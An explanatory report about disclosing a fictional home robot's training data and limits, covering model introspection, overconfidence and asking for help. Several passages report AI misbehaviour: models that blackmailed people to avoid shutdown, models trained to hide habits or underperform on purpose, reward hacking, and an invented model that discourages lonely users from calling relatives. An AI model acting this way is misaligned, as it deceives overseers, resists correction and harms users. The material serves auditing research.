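The maker could take several facts from it. The training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts or captions. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its own crawler, GPTBot, as sources. It also used data from partners, text from earlier GPT models, material that professionals created for the purpose, and users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings.

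The summary does not support shortening all this to "mostly text from the internet", because it gives no share for any source. It reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, so a maker selling Wren in Malta could not tell from it how much of the text was Maltese. OpenAI lists types of website, such as patent repositories and regional portals, where the template calls for websites. The audio includes conversations, but the summary mentions neither children nor dementia care.

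The summary does not discuss conversations that reach the model through other companies' products, as Marta's would, so only the maker's contract can settle whether OpenAI may train on them. The summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" without naming them, so the maker would have to confirm that it covers the version Wren is running before relying on it.

AIAL gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Summaries from other large commercial developers got similar grades.

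### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires some of the same information. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system they make available to Californians, if they released or substantially modified it in 2022 or later. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup counts twelve types of information that the documentation must cover, including who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain consumers' information or synthetic data.

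The developer must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. For a companion robot, the answer could be revealing, but the developer of a general-purpose model can answer in general terms. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and did not give details about particular datasets.

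A robot maker may have to file its own documentation. ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* treats fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) advises companies to check whether they count as developers. Wren's maker only writes a system prompt for the language model, so it probably does not count as the model's developer.

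### How the robot is not trained

One of the academics in the Cambridge workshops wanted to know how a robot "is not trained". Makers could once have answered fairly well. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) write in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* that before large language models, social robots typically adapted to people using data from small, controlled studies. The participants were relatively similar, the task was narrow, and the designers knew who had taken part. Robots like Wren depend on models trained on internet-scale data, over which the robots' designers have far less control.

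This is an argument rather than a measurement, and designers can know who took part and still have a poor sample. A robot tuned on university students may not work well with older people, but its designers can at least say that no older people took part.

Wren contains both kinds of system. The maker can search its 12,000 pictures and report that none shows a stairlift, but it cannot search the language model's training data. Doğan and colleagues recommend combining large models with small datasets that designers create together with underrepresented users. Wren's maker could describe such a dataset completely, but it would know no more about the pretraining.

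A family choosing a robot for someone with dementia needs to know whether anyone deliberately prepared it for such people and checked the result. The maker can state, "We have not trained or tested Wren for people with dementia," and can verify this from its own records. "Not trained on dementia care" is probably false of the language model if taken literally, because its more than 10 trillion tokens of training text almost certainly include advice for carers. "Trained on dementia care" would then be true, but it would badly mislead the family.

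Questions about children's speech should go to the speech company, because Wren's language model receives only text. If the company trained its speech recognition only on adult voices, Wren may mishear a four-year-old, even if the language model was trained on many children's books. The speech recognition, the language model and the synthetic voice each have to be checked for the user's own language.

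When a supplier's document doesn't mention something, the maker can say only that it doesn't know. Occasionally a document does rule something out. For example, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 marks audio and video as "not applicable", so a maker using that model could say that the model was not trained on sound recordings. The maker should not add that the model's training included no spoken language, because the same summary lists speech-to-text models among the sources of synthetic data.

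### Why the training does not tell you how Wren will behave

Even with every fact in the table, the maker could not predict how Wren would answer Marta after a bad night, because a list of the data does not show which habits the model will carry into situations the data did not cover.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model an extra stage of training on documents chosen to make it either less or more aligned, meaning less or more inclined to behave as its developers intend. The documents chosen to make it less aligned worsened its behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chats and tasks, the two sets of documents led to similar scores. Someone who had read an accurate description of the documents would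 probably have predicted a clear difference. These are early results from one model.

Fine-tuning aimed at a particular behaviour can also have less effect than intended. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes an Anthropic study of models that blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail in the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

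So "we trained Wren to be patient with confused people" could be true and still give Marta little idea of how Wren would treat her confused mother. But this evidence is about conduct. Training data are a better guide to a model's knowledge. For example, a model trained on very little Maltese text will probably write poor Maltese. Marta can also learn from a training statement which companies are involved and whether they may use her conversations, neither of which requires predicting Wren's behaviour.

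### Trade secrets

Model companies have a reason to hold back some of this. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported xAI's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

California's attorney general replied that the disclosures help consumers choose between models (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). A district court refused to suspend the law for xAI. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

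Marta does not need most of the information a model company would want to keep secret, such as the exact mix of training data, from which a competitor could learn a lot. She wants to know whether anyone prepared the robot for a person like her mother, and the company can answer that without revealing any dataset. The amount of data in each language is more sensitive because it is part of the mix, but a rough range for each language would reveal little and would be enough for a robot maker.

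Fuller disclosure is possible. AIAL gave its best grades to models from the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. But both develop their models openly, so they have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or xAI. If a supplier refuses to answer, the robot's maker should tell users that it asked and was refused.

### A training statement for Wren

The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a statement that Wren's maker could print or have the robot speak. It assumes that Wren uses GPT-6 Astra. Wren, its maker and the replies from its speech and vision suppliers are invented, but the description of GPT-6 Astra's data comes from the real summary. The statement's last sentence mentions contracts because the maker has a record of what its suppliers have promised but not of what they do. The maker should date the statement and recheck it whenever a supplier changes a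 model.

| Sentence | Record |
|---|---|
| Wren's replies come from GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI. | Rental contract; model name in the server settings |
| OpenAI trained it on text, images, sound and video, including web pages and conversations from products such as ChatGPT. | OpenAI's public summary, 2 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's summary does not say how much was in each language. | The same summary |
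| We have not trained the model further, but we give it written instructions. | Engineering log; current system prompt |
| Another company trained Wren's speech recognition and has not told us whether it used children's voices. | The speech company's reply to our questions |
| A third company trained the face recognition, and adding your face does not retrain it. | The vision company's technical documentation |
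| We trained the obstacle detector on pictures from 40 homes. | Datasheet for the pictures |
| We have not trained or tested Wren for dementia care. | Training and test records |
| We do not train on your conversations, and our contracts forbid our suppliers to do so. | Data-use policy; contracts with all suppliers that receive conversations |

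## Whether a language model can report what its training taught it

The training statement for Wren omits some details, such as how much of the training text was in each language. GPT-6 Astra was trained on that text, so it seems natural to ask the model about them.

Experiments give only narrow support to the idea that a language model can report what its training taught it. Some models can describe a habit they learned in fine-tuning, especially after extra training in describing habits. None of the experiments below shows a model reporting who supplied its data or when its developer collected them.

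### Three ways to be right

A model can give a correct answer about its training because its developer trained it to. If GPT-6 Astra answers "OpenAI made me", it is probably repeating something from its fine-tuning or a system prompt.

The model can also infer the answer. If someone asks whether it tends to be wordy, it could rely on the general knowledge that chatbots usually are, or on the long replies it has just given Marta.

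The last possibility, and the only one that counts as introspection, is that the answer may draw on what training changed inside the model, so that a differently trained model would have answered differently.

The maker should find out which kind of answer it is getting, because each kind goes wrong in different circumstances. A trained answer can become outdated, for example when a new version of the model repeats an old description of itself. An inference describes a typical chatbot, so it is wrong where Wren's model is unusual, and those differences are what Marta most needs to know about. An introspective answer should change when the model's habit changes.

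Under the strict test in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data, could not report that fact. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" would probably fail, because it is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" would fail if the training data contained many corrected sums, but might pass if it contained none.

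### Models that name the wrong developer

Users have reported that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduces itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. According to *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, Anthropic reports that Moonshot used millions of exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude data. The paper also tested whether three leading models could tell which AI had written a text, and all three attributed almost all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude.

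Kimi K3's false answer therefore probably comes from its training data. But a user who hears "I am Claude" learns something false and needs other evidence to find the cause. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), which classifies such confusions, attributes some to a more ordinary cause, general training data that mention popular AI services.

Most models usually name their developer correctly. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an online test of 48 models in ten languages, collected 50,700 answers. The models identified themselves in 84.5 percent of these and named another company in 8.2 percent.

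Indirect questions produce more errors. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, and asked up to three follow-up questions if a model did not answer directly. They tested 16 models in 90 or 120 conversations each. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a false identity outright in 82 percent of its conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano hardly ever did. The rate fell from 61 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for Kimi K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect, but have not confirmed, that developers trained the newer versions more on their identity. If so, the improvement came from training the models better to answer such questions, and a later version can lose it, as Kimi K3 did.

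Even models that can name their developer tend not to identify which model they are. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The models gave the right family name in 314 trials but never the exact model. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found the same with the newest Claude and OpenAI models when no system prompt named the model. When he let models search the web and run tests on themselves, they mostly inferred their identity from outside evidence, by working out when their knowledge ended and assuming they were a model released after that date.

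Wren's system prompt does not name the language model. If Marta asks which model she is talking to, GPT-6 Astra will probably name the right company but may well give the wrong version.

### Describing a habit that nobody described to it

A model is more likely to be able to report a habit than a name by introspection, because the habit continues to affect what the model does. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without including any description of it. In one experiment, a model learned to choose the riskier gamble from examples that did not use words such as "risk". When asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold, while a model that learned the opposite choices described itself as cautious. Both models had seen the same kind of question, so the difference in their descriptions must have come from the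 choices they had learned.

Without further training, language models are unreliable at reporting what their training taught them, and they do badly with habits that appear only in certain situations. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to favour a topic only after a secret code. When the researchers directly asked one set of these models which topic they had been trained on, the answers averaged 1.21 on a five-point accuracy scale. Asking twenty varied questions raised the score only to 1.38.

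A model may also describe its habit correctly without the description depending on the habit. Fine-tuning could teach a model to take risks and, separately, to talk like someone who takes risks, and later training might then change one without changing the other. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) reviews several such doubts and concludes that self-reports are hard to distinguish from mimicry or from guesses an outsider could make.

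### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour can. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", without writing out the response first. They then gave GPT-4o the same amount and mix of training on Llama's behaviour, and tested how well both models predicted Llama's behaviour on kinds of task left out of this training.

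Llama and GPT-4o were each better at predicting their own behaviour than the other model was. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples, so more training did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

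This is good evidence that a model can have inside information about itself, but the model showed this only after it was trained to do so. Before that training, GPT-4o scored 32.6 percent, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer.

The models also failed on the questions Marta would be more likely to ask. They could not usefully predict the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama predicted fairly well, with 74.5 percent accuracy, whether it would change its answer when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?". But GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, with 76.5 percent accuracy.

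These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. But as Binder and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know what a model would do in such a situation can just run it. The experiment also concerned only a model's current behaviour, and a model could predict all its own answers without being able to identify which data led to them.

### Training a model to describe its habits

Researchers have since built a small adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. An adapter is a set of extra numbers added to a model, whose own numbers stay fixed.

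Goel and colleagues called their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic behind a secret code, and used 4,660 of them to train a single add-on to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 copies, the add-on scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for the model alone. It scored only 1.25 on copies fine-tuned on news stories, because it had learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of training.

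In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues used a five-step procedure to try to make the method work more widely.

1. They start with a single model, Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments.
2. They make copies with known habits, about 600 for the main add-on. To make one, they instruct the model to behave in a certain way, such as playing down fire risks, and collect its answers. Another model discards answers that do not show the habit. They then fine-tune a copy on the rest, without the instruction.
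3. They train one add-on across the copies. They attach it to each copy in turn and train it to answer questions about unusual behaviour with a true description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
4. They try the add-on on copies they had held back. Another model grades the descriptions from 1 to 10, and a second round of training teaches the add-on to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
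5. They attach the finished add-on to an unfamiliar model that someone else has fine-tuned from the same starting model, and ask it about its habits.

Accidental clues in the training text can lead copies to reveal their habits. The researchers therefore rewrote answers that stated a rule outright, and for some habits they added ordinary conversations or conversations with a false trigger.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits such as flattering users or quietly promoting Russia's interests. Their developers had also trained them not to admit these habits. An AI agent used the add-on to investigate each model and made ten guesses about its hidden habit. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent using the next-best tool and 44 percent using the best existing tool that examines a model's internal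 workings.

The 59 percent figure was measured with ten guesses allowed, so an auditor cannot assume that 59 percent of the add-on's descriptions are correct. But the add-on did describe the right habit at least once for 50 of the 56 models, all of which had learned to hide it.

Models with the add-on also failed to report the causes of their behaviour. One model had learned 52 behaviours that all served to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It reported 16 of them with the add-on and 2 without it, but never the aim behind them. Nine other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. With the add-on, they often reported that they complied with harmful requests, but never that the requests were in code.

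### False confessions

Shenoy and colleagues report that when the add-on is attached to a model with none of the habits the add-on learned to describe, the model still tends to report having one of them.

One of their tests included two models that had learned to underperform on purpose. With the add-on, these models said something of the sort in 33.0 percent of their answers, and models with other bad habits did so in 15.8 percent of theirs. If one in twenty fine-tuned models underperformed on purpose (an invented figure), one such answer would raise an auditor's estimate of the probability only to about one in ten. The researchers had no harmless models of this kind to compare, so they could not measure how often those would give such an answer.

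False reports were especially common when the add-on was attached to the original model instead of a fine-tuned copy. True reports also became rarer. For two test habits, 22 and 26 percent of answers described the habit when it came from later fine-tuning, compared with 8 and 10 percent when the starting model already had it.

Wren's maker has not fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra, so any odd habits the model has would come from OpenAI's own training. The method is weakest in this case, and this is the case an add-on built on GPT-6 Astra would have to handle.

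It is also debatable whether the report comes from the model or from the add-on. Geiping points out that the add-on is not part of the model it describes. But Shenoy and colleagues found that even a very small add-on works fairly well, which suggests that the model already holds the information and needs only a little help to express it. They do not claim that this is introspection in Binder's sense.

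### The habit can come long before the report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) followed a model while it was learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character weighed five features, such as noise and price, and the researchers set these weights at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense. The model saw only which option was right. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much weight it gave to each feature.

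| | Early in training (checkpoint 1,000) | Later (checkpoint 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Match between choices and the character's true preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between the model's reports and its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. At the early checkpoint the model was already choosing well but could hardly describe how. Its reports became accurate later, without any training in reporting. Five sizes of Qwen3 all learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report. By the end, two of the smaller models gave reports that tended to contradict their choices.

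A maker that asks a fine-tuned model about its new habits may therefore get a "no" even when the model already acts on them. A large Gemma model, however, learned to report its preferences without the same delay. The early dip in Qwen3-32B's accuracy also did not appear when the researchers let the model reason before answering, although they checked this in only one training run.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of honest reporting inside the models. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, one of each pair on top of the early version and one on top of the later version, and measured how far the same parts of the adapter drove both the choices and the reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. But the two groups overlapped, so a low score for one model does not show that its reports are wrong. (Whether models can report passing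 internal states is a separate question, and Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls the results "fairly messy".)

### Why a habit is different from a record

A model can act on a habit only if the habit is present in the model, so a report of the habit has something to draw on. A supplier's name or the date of a download need not be present at all. For example, a developer can buy a million conversations from a contractor and train on them without the contractor's name appearing in any of them.

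An add-on can recover the gist of a model's training data, as well as its habits, if the data set is small and uniform and the add-on has been trained on thousands of similar cases. Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of a model on 100 invented news stories each, with all the stories for a given copy about the same event, and trained an add-on to recover the headline behind them. On copies it had not been trained on, the add-on scored 4.22 out of 5 with one model and 4.56 with another. GPT-6 Astra's training data, by contrast, was large and varied.

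Even these small experiments did not recover exact details. When Goel and colleagues trained add-ons to report the secret code instead of the hidden topic, the add-ons got 0 of 100 right with each of five models. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on never named the secret writing system. They say the likely reason is that the name had appeared only in users' messages, and the model had never learned to produce it in its own answers.

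| Question for Wren | What a self-report is worth | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Who made your language model? | Usually right, because developers train models to say it | The maker's contract |
| Which version is it? | Little, unless the system prompt gives it | Server settings |
| Where did the training data come from, and when? | Nothing that these experiments support | The model company's documents |
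| How much of the text was Maltese? | Nothing that these experiments support | The model company; a language test shows how good its Maltese is |
| Do you agree with people too easily? | A lead at best | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Did the maker's fine-tuning give you odd habits? | A lead, and a better one with an add-on | Tests before and after fine-tuning |

### For an auditor, not for Marta

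The maker should not let the language model answer Marta's questions about its training unaided, even if it usually names the right company. The training statement already names the company, and if the statement leaves something out, a fluent reply from the model would only hide the gap.

Putting the add-on into Wren would make matters worse. The add-on was trained to describe strange and harmful habits, and it does so too readily. Marta might ask an innocent question and hear Wren say it has played down fire risks, which it has never done.

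An auditor can make better use of the add-on, because an auditor can check its output. The add-on needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents GPT-6 Astra does not have, so Wren's maker could only ask OpenAI whether it has run such an audit. A maker that fine-tunes an open model could use the add-ons and code that Shenoy and colleagues have released, but each add-on works only with models derived from the same starting model. Building a new one requires first training hundreds of copies of the starting model.

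Suppose Wren's maker switches to Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tunes it on conversations between carers and their clients (this example and its numbers are invented). An auditor attaches the published add-on and asks the model 100 general questions. Most of the answers describe habits unrelated to the new training, but nine mention discouraging people from phoning their relatives. The auditor then removes the add-on and writes 200 test conversations in which a lonely person thinks of calling a daughter or a friend. The fine-tuned model talks the person out of it in 31 of them, and the original Llama does so in 2. These test results, rather than the nine answers, are the evidence that the maker has a fault to fix before it sells the robot.

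## Finding and stating what the robot cannot do

Wren's maker has to test the finished robot to find out what it cannot do. The speech company may know how often its software mishears people in general, but it has never tried the software with Wren's microphones in a kitchen like Marta's. The language model has no record of how Wren's earlier attempts went.

### Five reasons why a request can fail

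Suppose Marta asks Wren to see whether her mother is awake, and Wren doesn't move. A door sill may be in the way, or Wren may have misheard her. The language model may have misread a correct transcript, the maker may have forbidden Wren to enter bedrooms, or the job may need a remote operator when none is on duty. Marta sees the same motionless robot each time, but what she can do about it differs. (The examples in the table are invented.)

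| Cause | Example | How the maker finds it | What Marta can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body can't do it | Wren's wheels stop at a 2-centimetre step | Measure it | Keep Wren on one floor |
| The sensors miss something | The microphones pick up the television along with her voice | Vary noise, light and distance | Turn the television off |
| The language model gets it wrong | Wren sets a reminder for the wrong day | Compare replies with correct ones | Check reminders that matter |
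| The maker has forbidden it | Wren gives no medical advice | Try to make Wren break the rule | Ask a pharmacist |
| It needs a remote operator | Wren can't free itself from a rug | Test with the operators disconnected | Find out when operators work |

A robot's physical limits are the easiest to state. 1X lists a carrying limit of 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and a battery life of four hours for its humanoid home robot NEO. But these figures describe only the most the robot's body could do. Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that although NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

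"I can't give medical advice" would be false, because the language model can produce plenty of it. "My maker doesn't allow me to give medical advice" is true, though the model may sometimes break the rule, so the maker should measure how often that happens. (Mistakes in recognising faces are sensor limits too, but they need tests of their own.)

### Testing Wren with the television on

Before testing, the maker has to define success. In this example, Wren has handled a request if it does what the person asked on the first try and without an operator's help. The testers make requests in a quiet room and with the television on. A human reviewer judges the results from video, since Wren's own account may be wrong. All the results below are invented.

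| | Quiet room | Television on |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 100 |
| Handled | 164 (82%) | 58 (58%) |
| Failed: speech misheard | 9 (4.5%) | 30 (30%) |
| Failed: wrong reply or action | 21 (10.5%) | 8 (8%) |
| Failed: wheels stuck | 6 (3%) | 4 (4%) |

Sorting the failures by cause shows that the television mainly affects hearing. A better language model would do little about the 30 misheard requests.

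Another 100 requests with the television on would probably not produce exactly 58 successes. A 95 percent confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with the result. For a success rate p in n attempts, one standard version, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.58 and n = 100, this gives roughly 48 to 67 percent. The interval for the quiet room is 76 to 87 percent. The two are far enough apart that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

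However, the interval accounts only for chance. If four engineers with clear voices made all 100 requests, it doesn't measure how well Wren would hear Marta's mother.

A small test of a rare emergency can mislead even when the robot passes every trial. Suppose the maker stages 20 falls and Wren calls for help every time (these numbers are also invented). The lower end of the Wilson interval is still only 84 percent, so Wren might fail to call for help in about one fall in six. The maker would need many more staged falls before it could tell Marta to rely on Wren.

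The maker could print this about the television: "Wren gets about four in ten requests wrong with the television on, and about two in ten wrong if you turn it off first." The intervals can go in the manual. Marta now knows to turn the television off before asking for something important, and that she should still check the result.

A user cannot act on the warning "I may make mistakes." It is true of a robot that fails once in a thousand requests and of one that fails four times in ten, and it is true whether the television is on or off. No test result could show it to be false, so a maker can print it without testing anything.

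### Why people expect more

A person who speaks fluently can nearly always understand speech too, but a robot uses separate parts to speak and to understand speech. Deshmukh, Lohan and colleagues (2018), in *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI*, used an office robot with an expressive head and a synthetic voice but no speech recognition. In one experiment, its greeting had to include the words "I cannot hear you", followed by a request to use the tablet.

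Parents could not tell how much the robot Jibo understood, although it doesn't look much like a person. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) classes it as only abstractly humanoid, since it has just a torso, a head and an upright posture. Users may also expect more of Wren than it can do, even though it doesn't look human at all, because its language model can discuss stairs intelligently but its wheels cannot climb them.

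High expectations make disappointment worse. Deshmukh and colleagues describe an experiment by Paepcke and Takayama with the robot dog AIBO and the toy dinosaur Pleo. The researchers raised some people's expectations and lowered others'. Those with high expectations ended up more disappointed and rated the robot as less competent. This is evidence about the effect of what people hear beforehand rather than of human-like form, but the maker controls what people hear. It suggests that stating limits frankly can make customers happier with the same robot.

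### Whether a model can predict its own success

If Marta asks Wren whether it can hear her over the television, a language model answering unaided has to predict its own success. Researchers have tested such predictions by asking models how likely they are to succeed and comparing the answers with their actual results. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one, so a model that predicts 70 percent and achieves 50 percent is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

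Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks.

Later studies also found large gaps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models review software fixes written by themselves or by other models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's estimates of its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems, nine of which it solved. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and large models' predictions for command-line tasks, and *OWE-Bench* (2026) compares agents' forecasts of their engineering scores with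 their actual ones.

| Model | Task | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Fixing software | 38 (predicted 73%, actual 35%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixing software | 55 (predicted 77%, actual 22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixing software | 34 (predicted 61%, actual 27%) |
| A frontier model | Open mathematical problems | 51 (predicted 62%, actual 10%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | 13 to 15 |
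| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | Command-line tasks | 38 to 41 |
| All models in OWE-Bench | Engineering scores | 13 to 40 |

The small model's result matters to makers who want to run the language model on the robot itself for privacy, because a model that runs there usually has to be small.

These tasks are very different from those in Marta's kitchen. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *EmbodiedMonitor*, which used 100 tasks in simulated buildings, mostly homes. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and sometimes made an action fail, for instance by making the simulated robot drop an object. The simulator kept an accurate record of progress that the models could not access.

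Late in the tasks, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 points. They often failed to detect when something had gone wrong. In one run, the task was to wash and then eat some bread. The model made the robot eat an aubergine, inferred that the robot had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 96 percent confidence.

Not every model errs in the same direction. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low when forecasting the results of experiments they had designed. Forecasting experiments is a different skill from predicting whether they can do a job, but the result shows that a maker can't correct every model by subtracting 20 points. Newer models may not have better self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models' predictions about their own behaviour matched the behaviour of smaller models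 about as well as they matched their own.

A model's confidence can still be useful for ranking its attempts. In the study of mathematical problems, a solved problem had received a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yang and colleagues reduced the errors in all eight models' confidence by adjusting it to match results on other tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains a model's confidence on whether its attempts succeeded, which made it a reliable early warning of failure. Wren should therefore not tell Marta the raw number, but its software could use a corrected one to decide when to ask her for help.

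### How a robot can decide to ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called KnowNo for this decision. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. KnowNo works in five steps.

1. The language model lists four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
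2. The model chooses a letter, and the software reads off the probability the model gives to each one.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people collect typical situations and label the right action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each situation, the software calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly.
4. The maker chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 15 percent. The software sorts the 400 scores from low to high and takes the one at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. Call this score q.
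5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose q is 0.80, so Wren keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20. Marta says "See if she's awake" while both Anna and Marta's mother are in bed. The model gives 0.55 to Anna's room and 0.35 to her mother's. Both survive, so Wren asks which one she means. (These numbers are invented.)

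The method, known as conformal prediction, works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 400 old ones. Its score is therefore no higher than the 341st at least 341 times in 401, or 85 percent of the time, and in those cases the right action is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model is overconfident, since the threshold comes from its past results. An overconfident model simply makes the robot ask more often. (The 85 percent is an average over possible sets of 400 situations. Ren and colleagues use a stricter threshold to get a guarantee that very probably holds for the one set they have.)

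Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods they compared it with. But the guarantee applies only if the person answers correctly, the robot can carry out the action, and the new home resembles the situations people labelled. If the maker collected those situations in quiet flats, the promised 85 percent may not hold in a noisy house.

Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check of whether an action is feasible, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that the robot asks less often while keeping the guarantee. Tasks with many steps remain difficult because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption that new situations resemble those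 used for calibration is less plausible in such tasks.

### When the ability belongs to a remote operator

Researchers have long used hidden operators to make robots seem more capable than they are, a technique called the Wizard-of-Oz method. An operator can also make a commercial robot useful before its software is ready. The buyer then needs to know which abilities depend on the operator.

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced NEO at $20,000 for early buyers. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, so what follows is mostly the company's promises.

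1X says that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely through chores it doesn't know. But The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told the press human operators would do most of the work at first. A buyer could be confused about laundry, for example, because the launch announcement lists folding it among the chores NEO does, while the product page uses laundry as its example of a job for an operator.

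Captain Compliance's *Privacy and Security Risks of the 1X Neo Robot* says that the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees and hears the home through the robot's sensors. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners will be able to set the hours when operators may take control, have faces blurred, and mark rooms, such as bedrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control. The robot's camera may still see into a bedroom through an open door, so an owner should ask about that too.

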